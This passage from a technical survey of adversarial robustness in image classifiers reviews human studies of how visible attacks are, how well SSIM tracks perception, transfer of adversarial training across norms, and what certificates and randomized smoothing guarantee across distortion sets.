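*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks at the same nominal radius of 16. Ten participants each saw 40 attacked images and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84 per cent of the images from one attack, 54 per cent from another and about 30 per cent from each of the remaining two. Because participants had to pick half the images, these percentages show how conspicuous the attacks were relative to each other, not how often people detected them. In a separate test that included clean images, participants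 flagged 42 per cent of the images from M-Attack-V2, one of the two least conspicuous attacks.

### Whether altered images look authentic

Some attacks drop the pixel norm and recolour or regenerate the image, on the theory that people will accept a visible change if it looks natural. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 346 participants. Each rated 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial images from one attack on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), without seeing matched pairs. Three of the attacks changed colours and three used diffusion models.

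All six attacks failed the test set by Fazlija and colleagues, which allowed a difference of at most 0.2 points between the average ratings of real and adversarial images. The smallest difference was 1.1, for AdvPP, which fooled the adversarially trained classifier on only 8 per cent of images. The most successful attack, a recolouring method called NCF, fooled it on 92 per cent, but its images had the lowest average rating, −1.69. Fooling an undefended classifier might have required less conspicuous changes.

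The study included no standard $\ell_p$ attack for comparison. Its scale also does not distinguish suspicious alterations from ordinary damage such as compression or blur, so the study does not show whether people would mistake nuclear-norm perturbations for blur, as the descriptions by Kazemi and colleagues suggest.

### Small changes that alter the label

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked 399 people to name the object or digit in small images. One group saw the original images, a second saw images altered to fool only a network, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to mislead people too. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the original label.

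| Limit on the change | Originals | Meant to fool the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$, MNIST, 4 to 5% of pixels on average | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| $\ell_2$, CIFAR-10, distance 6 | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| $\ell_\infty$, CIFAR-10, distance 0.1 | 91 | 79 | 36 |

A small norm therefore does not guarantee that the label stays the same, even if ordinary attacks within that norm rarely change it. Participants were also confident in their answers about the digits that misled them, with an average confidence of 4.19 out of 5. But the CIFAR-10 distances were large. An $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual limit of 8/255, and an $\ell_2$ distance of 6 is twelve times the common limit of 0.5.

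Labels can also change at 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 radius. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 test images that a strong defended model got wrong under AutoAttack at this radius. They judged 727 invalid because the correct object was no longer recognisable. In 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the model. The raters were few and not independent, and some images may have been unclear before the attack. The 727 invalid images make up only about 7 per cent of the full test set, so most CIFAR-10 images kept their labels at 8/255, although people could usually see perturbations of that size on the larger bird photographs.

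The model used to make the perturbation also affects how people respond. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people perturbed photographs for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine animal categories each showed. The perturbations had an $\ell_2$ budget of 30, about two and a half times the $\ell_2$ length of an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that changes every value by 8/255. Perturbations made with an ordinary network barely affected people's answers, but those made with an adversarially trained network changed about 90 per cent of them. When the attack aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance.

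Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched directly for small changes that alter a digit's label. For each MNIST digit, their attack found a training image of another class that was similar after small shifts and rotations, and used it to guide the perturbation. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the labellers agreed on a new label.

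The $\ell_0$ attack succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, changing an average of 26 pixels when it succeeded. The automatic $\ell_\infty$ attack succeeded on 21 per cent of digits at radius 0.3 and 37 per cent at 0.4. Hand edits by one of the researchers succeeded on 26 per cent at radius 0.3 and 88 per cent at 0.4.

These changes also expose a weakness in certificates, which can correctly guarantee that a network keeps its original label for an image that people now label differently. One network had a certified accuracy of at least 87 per cent at radius 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that radius, it gave the original test label 96 per cent of the time but agreed with the human labellers on only 63 per cent (the paper's introduction gives 60). On the handmade examples, agreement with the labellers fell to 12 per cent.

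Tramèr and colleagues also explain why no simple distance can match labels perfectly. If every image of a class were closer to all other images of that class than to any image of another class, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image by its nearest example. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as the classification task itself. A distortion set may meet the weaker requirement of containing no label changes if it is a small enough ball, but it will then leave out many harmless changes, such as slight rotations and shifts.

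### What SSIM scores can support

Kazemi and colleagues report SSIM scores for nuclear-norm perturbations, but SSIM may not match human judgements of visible damage. The best evidence that it does comes from *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019). Eighteen people rated the visible damage in 360 adversarial images, made from 12 photographs with six attacks at five strengths each. The rank correlation between SSIM and the average ratings was 0.939, where 1 would mean that both put the images in the same order.

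Fezza and colleagues conclude that $\ell_p$ norms are unsuitable and that image-quality scores are a better choice. Their results support this for $\ell_\infty$, which had a correlation of 0.645, but $\ell_2$ reached 0.958 and ranked the images slightly better than SSIM did. The images ranged from unchanged in appearance to badly damaged, so any measure that grows steadily with the strength of an attack would do well.

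SSIM contains information that the $\ell_2$ norm lacks. In the $\ell_2$ experiment by Sharif and colleagues, both kinds of attack used perturbations with the same $\ell_2$ norm, but people made far more mistakes on the kind that started from images with low SSIM.

However, two pictures can have a high SSIM score even when their content differs. Sharif and colleagues swapped one actor's face for another's and measured an SSIM of 0.95 between the two pictures, compared with 0.87 after adding noise to the original. A slight transformation can also produce a low score, as it did for a picture of a horse that scored only 0.36.

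SSIM also matches the ratings in SCOOTER poorly. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 image-similarity measures with people's ratings, separately for each attack, and found none that tracked the ratings reliably. Some of the correlations may be low because many images had only one or two ratings. That is unlikely to explain SSIM's result on SemanticAdv, a colour-shifting attack with about nine ratings per image, where SSIM's correlation was only 0.071 and another measure's was 0.459. SemanticAdv changes hue and saturation, which SSIM can miss because it compares brightness patterns.

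An attack that optimises a similarity score can exploit the score's errors. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal, 2023) showed that imperceptible perturbations could reverse every tested metric's ranking of two distorted images by similarity to an original. LPIPS was one of those metrics, so a small LPIPS distance does not prove that the visible change is small.

SSIM scores are reasonable evidence that a perturbation becomes more visible as its radius grows. They are much weaker evidence that people would find a low-rank perturbation less noticeable than an $\ell_\infty$ one, because the two distort the image in different ways.

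### Structured attacks tested on people

Human tests cover only some structured attacks. *IAP* (2025) tested a patch attack that takes visibility into account when choosing the patch's location and pattern. Its 28 participants, all with a background in machine learning, compared clean and attacked images. They correctly identified 4.2 per cent of the IAP images and 94.5 per cent of those from a comparison attack, MPGD. For sparse perturbations, Sharif and colleagues found that people could still read digits that had been altered to attack the network, but their results do not show whether people noticed the changed pixels.

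The claims about nuclear-norm perturbations rest on weaker evidence. Kazemi and colleagues judged invisibility and blur from example pictures, and Wong and colleagues also used examples to describe how transport perturbations look. Xu and colleagues compared StrAttack with heat maps, which measures how much its perturbations overlap with the image regions a network relies on, not what a person would notice.

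## Tests and guarantees of robustness across sets

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to resist the perturbations that one attack finds in one distortion set. Researchers test whether that resistance carries over to another set by attacking the trained classifier with perturbations from that set. Certificates sometimes give a firmer answer, because a proof of robustness over one set also holds for every set inside it.

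### Training on one set and attacking in another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 4/255, $\ell_1$ attacks of radius 7.84, or both. To train against both, they used either the more harmful of each image's two attacked versions ("worst" in the table) or both versions ("average"). In the last column, an image counts as correct only if no attack in either set changes its prediction. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

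| Training attacks | Clean images | $\ell_\infty$ attacks | $\ell_1$ attacks | Either set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| $\ell_1$ | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, average | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Both, worst | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Training on $\ell_1$ attacks protected considerably against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks gave little protection against $\ell_1$ attacks. The best network trained on both fell 5.3 and 3.7 points short of the two networks trained on a single attack type. Both jointly trained networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty was generalising to new ones.

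*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) cautions that these accuracies might fall if the attacks restarted from several random points, and says that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarts. But Tramèr and Boneh's paper lists 20 restarts for CIFAR-10, so the objection seems to concern an earlier version.

Robustness transferred even less well with rotations and small shifts. The $\ell_\infty$-trained network kept only about 9 per cent accuracy against them, and a network trained on them had zero accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

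On MNIST, testing with a gradient attack alone would have overstated how well robustness transfers from $\ell_\infty$ to $\ell_1$ attacks. A network trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 0.3 kept 66.9 per cent accuracy under SLIDE, the gradient-based $\ell_1$ attack, but only 15.0 per cent under an $\ell_1$ attack that uses no gradients. Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the network's first layer, which had learned to ignore pixel values below 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so the gradient there is zero and the attacker cannot use it to choose which pixels to brighten. Networks trained on $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks together also learned to ignore low pixel values, and the best of them withstood all the attacks on only 52.4 per cent of images.

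### A problem in which no classifier can resist both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh also prove that the conflict is unavoidable in a simple two-class problem. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$. It also has $d$ weak features, each normally distributed around $\eta$ times the label, where $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$. A single weak feature reveals almost nothing about the label, but many together are informative.

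An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with radius $2\eta$ can shift every weak feature to follow the distribution of the other class, and an $\ell_1$ attacker with radius 2 can flip the strong feature. After the $\ell_\infty$ attack, an input of class $+1$ has a strong feature typical of $+1$ and weak features typical of $-1$. An input of class $-1$ looks the same after the $\ell_1$ attack. A classifier cannot distinguish these inputs, although their correct labels differ, so its accuracies under the two attacks add up to 100 per cent, and their average is no better than guessing.

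With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.02$, the $\ell_\infty$ attacker changes each weak feature by 0.04. The $\ell_1$ norm of this perturbation is 400, which is 200 times the $\ell_1$ attacker's budget. Each attacker can therefore corrupt features that the other barely affects. Real images are less extreme, as the modest losses on CIFAR-10 show.

An attacker can also combine two sets, using a share $\beta$ of one budget and $1-\beta$ of the other. If both sets are convex, this produces all mixtures of their points. A linear function is never larger at a mixture of two points than at the better of the two, so the attacker gains nothing by combining the sets against a linear classifier. Against the best jointly trained CIFAR-10 network, mixing $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations lowered accuracy only from 61.1 to 58.0 per cent. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ noise with rotations and shifts, whose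 set is not convex, lowered accuracy from 65.7 to 56.0 per cent on the corresponding network.

### Testing over a range of radii

Comparing two distortion sets at only one radius each may reveal more about the choice of radii than about the sets. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, therefore used five attacks at six or seven radii each, 32 combinations in all, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Three of the attacks used the usual norms. The other two were an elastic attack, which warps the image smoothly, and a JPEG attack, which changes the coefficients of the compressed image. The researchers drew only conclusions that did not depend on how the radii of different attacks correspond.

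Training on elastic attacks with a radius of 4 or more generally improved accuracy against large elastic attacks but lowered it against every other kind. Networks trained on $\ell_2$ attacks did slightly worse than $\ell_\infty$-trained ones against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but better against all other attacks.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, turned this approach into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. A network's score against an attack $A$ is

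$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)} ,$$

where Acc is its accuracy at radius $\varepsilon_k$ and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training on $A$ itself achieved at that radius. The overall score averages six attacks outside the usual training sets: $\ell_1$, elastic, JPEG, and simulated fog, snow and textured noise. The table shows part of their results, with radii in brightness levels from 0 to 255. The second column gives the largest $\ell_2$ norm that the training set allows, ignoring the box constraint.

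| Training set | Largest $\ell_2$ norm | Clean accuracy (%) | $\ell_\infty$ score | $\ell_2$ score | Score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 4 | 1,552 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 8 | 3,104 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 32 | 12,415 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, radius 1,200 | 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
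| $\ell_2$, radius 2,400 | 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| $\ell_\infty$ radius 8 and $\ell_2$ radius 2,400 | 3,104 | 76.5 | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

Raising the $\ell_\infty$ training radius from 4 to 32 improved the $\ell_\infty$ score and lowered the others. Adding $\ell_\infty$ attacks to $\ell_2$ training doubled the computation and brought almost no improvement. The $\ell_1$ part of the overall score may be too high, because the benchmark's $\ell_1$ attack was a Frank-Wolfe method that Tramèr and Boneh found much weaker than SLIDE on undefended networks.

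Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published a revised benchmark in 2023 under the same title, with eight attacks on the full ImageNet. They recommend $\ell_2$ training as the stronger baseline, since a ResNet-50 trained that way averaged 13.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 10.0 per cent after $\ell_\infty$ training. The JPEG attack accounts for the whole difference. The two networks scored 39.7 and 6.9 per cent against it, but averaged 10.2 and 10.4 per cent over the other seven attacks. A vision transformer trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks scored 52.6 per cent against the JPEG attack, so robustness to it does not require $\ell_2$ training.

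Architecture and training data can matter more than adversarial training for robustness across distortion sets. ConvNeXt-V2-large is a modern convolutional network that was not adversarially trained. Its accuracy fell to zero under $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 4/255 but averaged 19.2 per cent on the eight attacks.

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested training methods that cover more than one $\ell_p$ ball. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, a network trained for several $\ell_p$ norms reached 51.1 per cent. They compare this with 21.4 per cent for the best network trained on a single norm, but elsewhere they list a single-norm network at 45.8 per cent, so the true gain is probably about five points. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, training within a perceptual-distance ball raised the average from 22.6 to 26.2 per cent.

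### Two explanations for failed transfer

A network may fail on a new distortion set because the patterns there differ from those in training. Liang and colleagues warn that adversarially trained networks may resist only the patterns used in training. But a network may also fail because the new set allows perturbations large enough to fool it whatever their pattern.

How far each set extends from the original image could explain the lopsided transfer on CIFAR-10. Within the valid pixel range, a perturbation of $\ell_1$ norm 7.84 can have an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 2.8, if seven values change by the full range and an eighth by the remainder. In the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 4/255, the $\ell_2$ norm is at most 0.87. However, which set extends further depends on the norm used to measure it, since the $\ell_\infty$ ball extends to 48 in $\ell_1$ norm, compared with 7.84 for the $\ell_1$ ball.

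An experimenter can rule out larger test distortions, in any norm, as the cause of a network's failures by choosing a test distortion set that lies wholly inside the training distortion set. If the network still fails, either the training attack must have missed harmful perturbations in the training distortion set, or the network must have failed to generalise to new images.

When neither set contains the other, an experimenter can use a crossed design, training one network on each set, scaling both attacks to the same $\ell_2$ norm, and running both attacks on both networks. If each network does relatively worse against the attack it was not trained on, a difference in $\ell_2$ size cannot be the reason. An undefended network is a useful control because one attack may do more harm even to a network with no defense.

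Attacks by Kazemi and colleagues on $\ell_2$-trained CIFAR-10 networks come close to such a test. The networks had trained at radius 0.5. At equal nominal radii, the nuclear-norm attack FWnucl and AutoAttack in an $\ell_2$ ball did almost equal damage:

| Network | FWnucl, 0.5 (%) | AutoAttack $\ell_2$, 0.5 (%) | FWnucl, 1 (%) | AutoAttack $\ell_2$, 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.2 | 66.6 | 33.3 | 33.4 |
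| Wide ResNet | 68.2 | 68.3 | 34.5 | 35.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 69.0 | 69.2 | 35.6 | 36.2 |

Kazemi and colleagues interpret such results as a failure of $\ell_2$ training against structured attacks, but the larger $\ell_2$ size of the perturbations is enough to explain the failure. As noted earlier, FWnucl matched the $\ell_2$ attack only by using more $\ell_2$ distortion. At radius 1, its perturbations had more than three times the $\ell_2$ norm used in training.

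The ImageNet-UA table supports the other explanation. The $\ell_\infty$ training set of radius 8 includes perturbations with a larger $\ell_2$ norm than any in the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 2,400, yet training on it gave lower scores against both the $\ell_2$ attack and the six other attacks. The $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 32 also contains the one of radius 4, but training on the larger ball instead of the smaller reduced the $\ell_2$ score from 73.6 to 41.9. The test attacks were the same, so larger test perturbations cannot explain the drop. Some of it may reflect the 13-point loss of accuracy on clean images, but most of it suggests that the network had specialised in $\ell_\infty$ patterns.

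### Recent multi-norm results and leading accuracies

Training on several norms still involves a compromise. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from an $\ell_\infty$-robust CIFAR-10 network and measured, among 21 attacks, how training on one affected robustness to others. Training on $\ell_p$ attacks helped against most semantic attacks, which alter the content or style of an image, but training on most semantic attacks harmed $\ell_p$ robustness. Over all pairs of attacks, the total losses exceeded the total gains.

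*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image to a suitable mixture of expert networks. It reports union accuracy, the share of images that withstand all three of the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. On CIFAR-100 this was 18.23 per cent, compared with 15.86 and 15.21 per cent for two earlier methods. On ImageNet-100 it was 39.65 per cent, compared with 37.52 and 35.84 per cent.

Union accuracy can cover fewer sets than it lists, because one set may contain another. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights, reports the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two choices of radii. The first is 2/255 in $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 in $\ell_2$ and 12 in $\ell_1$. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 2/255 has an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 0.43 on these images, so the $\ell_\infty$ ball lies inside the $\ell_2$ ball and adds nothing to the union. At the second choice,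 8/255, 1.5 and 12, no ball contains another.

Most public rankings cover one norm at a time. Liang and colleagues note that RobustBench has leaderboards only for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$. In May 2026, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page listed 71.1 per cent as the highest RobustBench accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, for a 2023 wide ResNet. That list has only three entries and omits at least one stronger model, the defended network in the 2024 scaling-law study of human labels, which kept 73.7 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius.

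Such figures are weak evidence of robustness to attacks in other norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models and found that their worst accuracy across several norms was on average 23.5 percentage points below their $\ell_\infty$ accuracy. The $\ell_1$ attacks were usually the most damaging for $\ell_\infty$-trained models. The size of the gap depends on the radii, and the customary radii allow perturbations of different sizes. On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_1$ radius of 12 allows an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 3.5 within the pixel range, about twice what an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 allows.

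### What a certificate for one norm implies for another

For a single matrix $\delta$ with singular values $s_i$,

$$\max_{j,k} |\delta_{jk}| \ \le\ \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i s_i^2} \ \le\ \sum_i s_i = \|\delta\|_{\mathrm{nuc}} .$$

The second inequality holds because squaring a sum of non-negative numbers gives their squares plus non-negative cross terms. Every matrix with nuclear norm at most $r$ therefore has $\ell_2$ norm at most $r$, so an $\ell_2$ certificate of radius $r$ covers the nuclear ball of radius $r$. The certificate also covers the $\ell_1$ ball and the group-norm ball (with $\ell_2$ inside the blocks) of radius $r$, by the nesting of unit balls in the one-step theory.

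For colour images, the same rule holds if the nuclear radius limits the sum over the three channels. If it limits each channel separately, an $\ell_2$ certificate of radius $r$ covers a nuclear radius of only $r/\sqrt{3}$ per channel, because of the factor of $\sqrt{3}$ noted earlier.

Going the other way is more expensive. A matrix with $k$ non-zero singular values satisfies $\|\delta\|_{\mathrm{nuc}} \le \sqrt{k}\,\|\delta\|_2$. For a 32-by-32 image with three channels, an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 allows

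$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} = 1.74 , \qquad \|\delta_c\|_{\mathrm{nuc}} \le \sqrt{32} \cdot 32 \cdot \tfrac{8}{255} = 5.68 ,$$

where $\delta_c$ is one channel. Both bounds are attainable if the box constraint allows. The nuclear norm reaches 5.68 when every value changes by 8/255 in a pattern of signs whose rows are all perpendicular to each other, and such patterns exist for 32-by-32 matrices.

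The next table applies these conversions to three certificates for such an image, again without the box constraint. Each entry is the largest radius the certificate is guaranteed to cover.

| Certificate | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | Nuclear, per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| $\ell_2$, radius 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Nuclear, radius 1 per channel | 1.4/255 | 0.18 | 1 |

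A successful attack does not contradict a certificate if the attack lies outside the set that the certificate covers. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that structured attacks may defeat $\ell_p$ certificates because no explicit translation between norms exists, but the inequalities above provide one.

Their concern is better founded if it is about which perturbations a certificate covers. An $\ell_\infty$ certificate at 8/255 gives almost no guarantee against a nuclear-norm attack of radius 1, since it covers nuclear-norm perturbations only up to a radius about 32 times smaller. A user who expects low-rank perturbations would do better to ask for an $\ell_2$ certificate.

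### A nuclear-norm attack on smoothed classifiers

Kazemi and colleagues also attacked networks with $\ell_2$ certificates from randomised smoothing, using the method of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019). A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times and predicts the class that the underlying network chooses most often. If that class has probability $p > 1/2$, no perturbation with $\ell_2$ norm below

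$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the prediction, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The worst case is a flat decision boundary. Moving a distance $R$ straight towards it lowers the probability from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - R/\sigma) = 1/2$. Since $p$ has to come from a finite sample of noisy images, the guarantee holds with a chosen high level of confidence instead of absolute certainty.

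The experiments used $\sigma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, so radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 require probabilities of 0.69, 0.84 and 0.93. The table gives the certified accuracy and the accuracy after FWnucl at the same nominal radius, both in per cent.

| Network | Radius | Certified in $\ell_2$ | After FWnucl |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.25 | 52.26 | 48.66 |
| | 0.5 | 39.94 | 38.37 |
| | 0.75 | 27.49 | 28.28 |
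| Wide ResNet | 0.25 | 55.90 | 53.89 |
| | 0.5 | 28.97 | 41.65 |
| | 0.75 | 16.83 | 30.75 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 50.04 | 49.77 |
| | 0.5 | 37.11 | 38.38 |
| | 0.75 | 24.77 | 27.95 |

On the two ordinary ResNets, accuracy fell to about the certified level. On the wide ResNet, it stayed 13 to 14 points higher at the two larger radii.

In four of the nine rows, accuracy after the attack is 0.3 to 3.6 points below the certified accuracy. The perturbations in these rows may lie outside the certified balls, because the radius appears to apply to each channel separately, as the norms in the CIFAR-10 attack experiments suggested. At the smallest radius, the $\ell_2$ norm over all three channels can then reach $0.25\sqrt{3} = 0.43$. The ResNet-18's certified accuracy at 0.43 must lie between 39.94 per cent, its value at 0.5, and 52.26 per cent, its value at 0.25, so its accuracy of 48.66 per cent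 after the attack does not contradict the certificate. The same explanation fits the other three rows. Sampling error, or different test images for the two columns, could also produce gaps of this size.

The attack therefore did not break the certificate. Nor does it show that smoothed networks are especially weak against low-rank patterns. To show that, Kazemi and colleagues would have needed to compare it with an $\ell_2$ attack of equal length on the same networks. For a given distortion set, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack, so the certificate is more informative when the two are close.

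### Smoothing for other distances

Gaussian noise suits the $\ell_2$ norm because its distribution is the same in every direction. Through the norm conversions, the resulting $\ell_2$ guarantee also covers nuclear, group and $\ell_1$ balls, but for $\ell_\infty$ balls the radius shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) studies noise distributions for other norms and proves that changing the noise cannot remove this dependence on dimension for $\ell_\infty$ if the certificate uses only how often the network predicts each class.

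Laplace noise, whose density is proportional to $e^{-|z|/b}$ in each coordinate, suits the $\ell_1$ norm. Moving the image by $\delta$ changes the density of any noisy image by a factor of at most $e^{\|\delta\|_1/b}$. If the top class has probability $p$, the other classes together have at most $(1-p)\,e^{\|\delta\|_1/b}$ after the move. The prediction cannot change while this is below one half, which gives the certified radius

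$$\|\delta\|_1 \ <\ b \,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)} .$$

With $p = 0.9$, the radius is $1.6\,b$.

Certifying a Wasserstein ball requires a separate method because an $\ell_2$ certificate covers only a very small one. Moving an amount $m$ of brightness from one pixel to another has a transport cost of at least $m$ and creates a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of $\sqrt{2}\,m$. By the triangle inequality, a rearrangement with total transport cost $W$ has an $\ell_2$ norm of at most $\sqrt{2}\,W$, so an $\ell_2$ certificate of 0.5 covers transport costs up to 0.35. Dividing this by the total brightness of a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, 1,536, gives a covered radius of 0.00023. The smallest radius in the attacks by Wu and colleagues was 0.001.

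Levine and Feizi's Wasserstein smoothing (2019) puts the noise on the flow of brightness instead of on the pixels. Let $f$ list how much brightness crosses each edge between neighbouring pixels, and let $D$ turn these flows into changes in pixel values. If the cost of a move is the number of horizontal and vertical steps, the transport distance between $x$ and $x'$ is the smallest $\|f\|_1$ for which $x' = x + Df$. The smoothed classifier evaluates the network on $x + Dz$, where $z$ is Laplace noise. At the altered image it evaluates

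$$x' + Dz = x + D(f + z) ,$$

so the attack only shifts the noise by $f$. The $\ell_1$ certificate applies directly, with the transport distance in place of $\|\delta\|_1$. If the cost is straight-line distance instead, the certified radius shrinks by a factor of at most $\sqrt{2}$, since the number of steps between two pixels is never more than $\sqrt{2}$ times the straight-line distance.

A robustness certificate for a perceptual distance such as LPIPS generally implies an $\ell_2$ certificate, but not the reverse. If a pixel change of $\ell_2$ norm $t$ moves the features by at most $Kt$, an LPIPS certificate of radius $R$ covers an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $R/K$. An $\ell_2$ certificate need not cover any LPIPS ball, because two images with very different pixels can have the same features.
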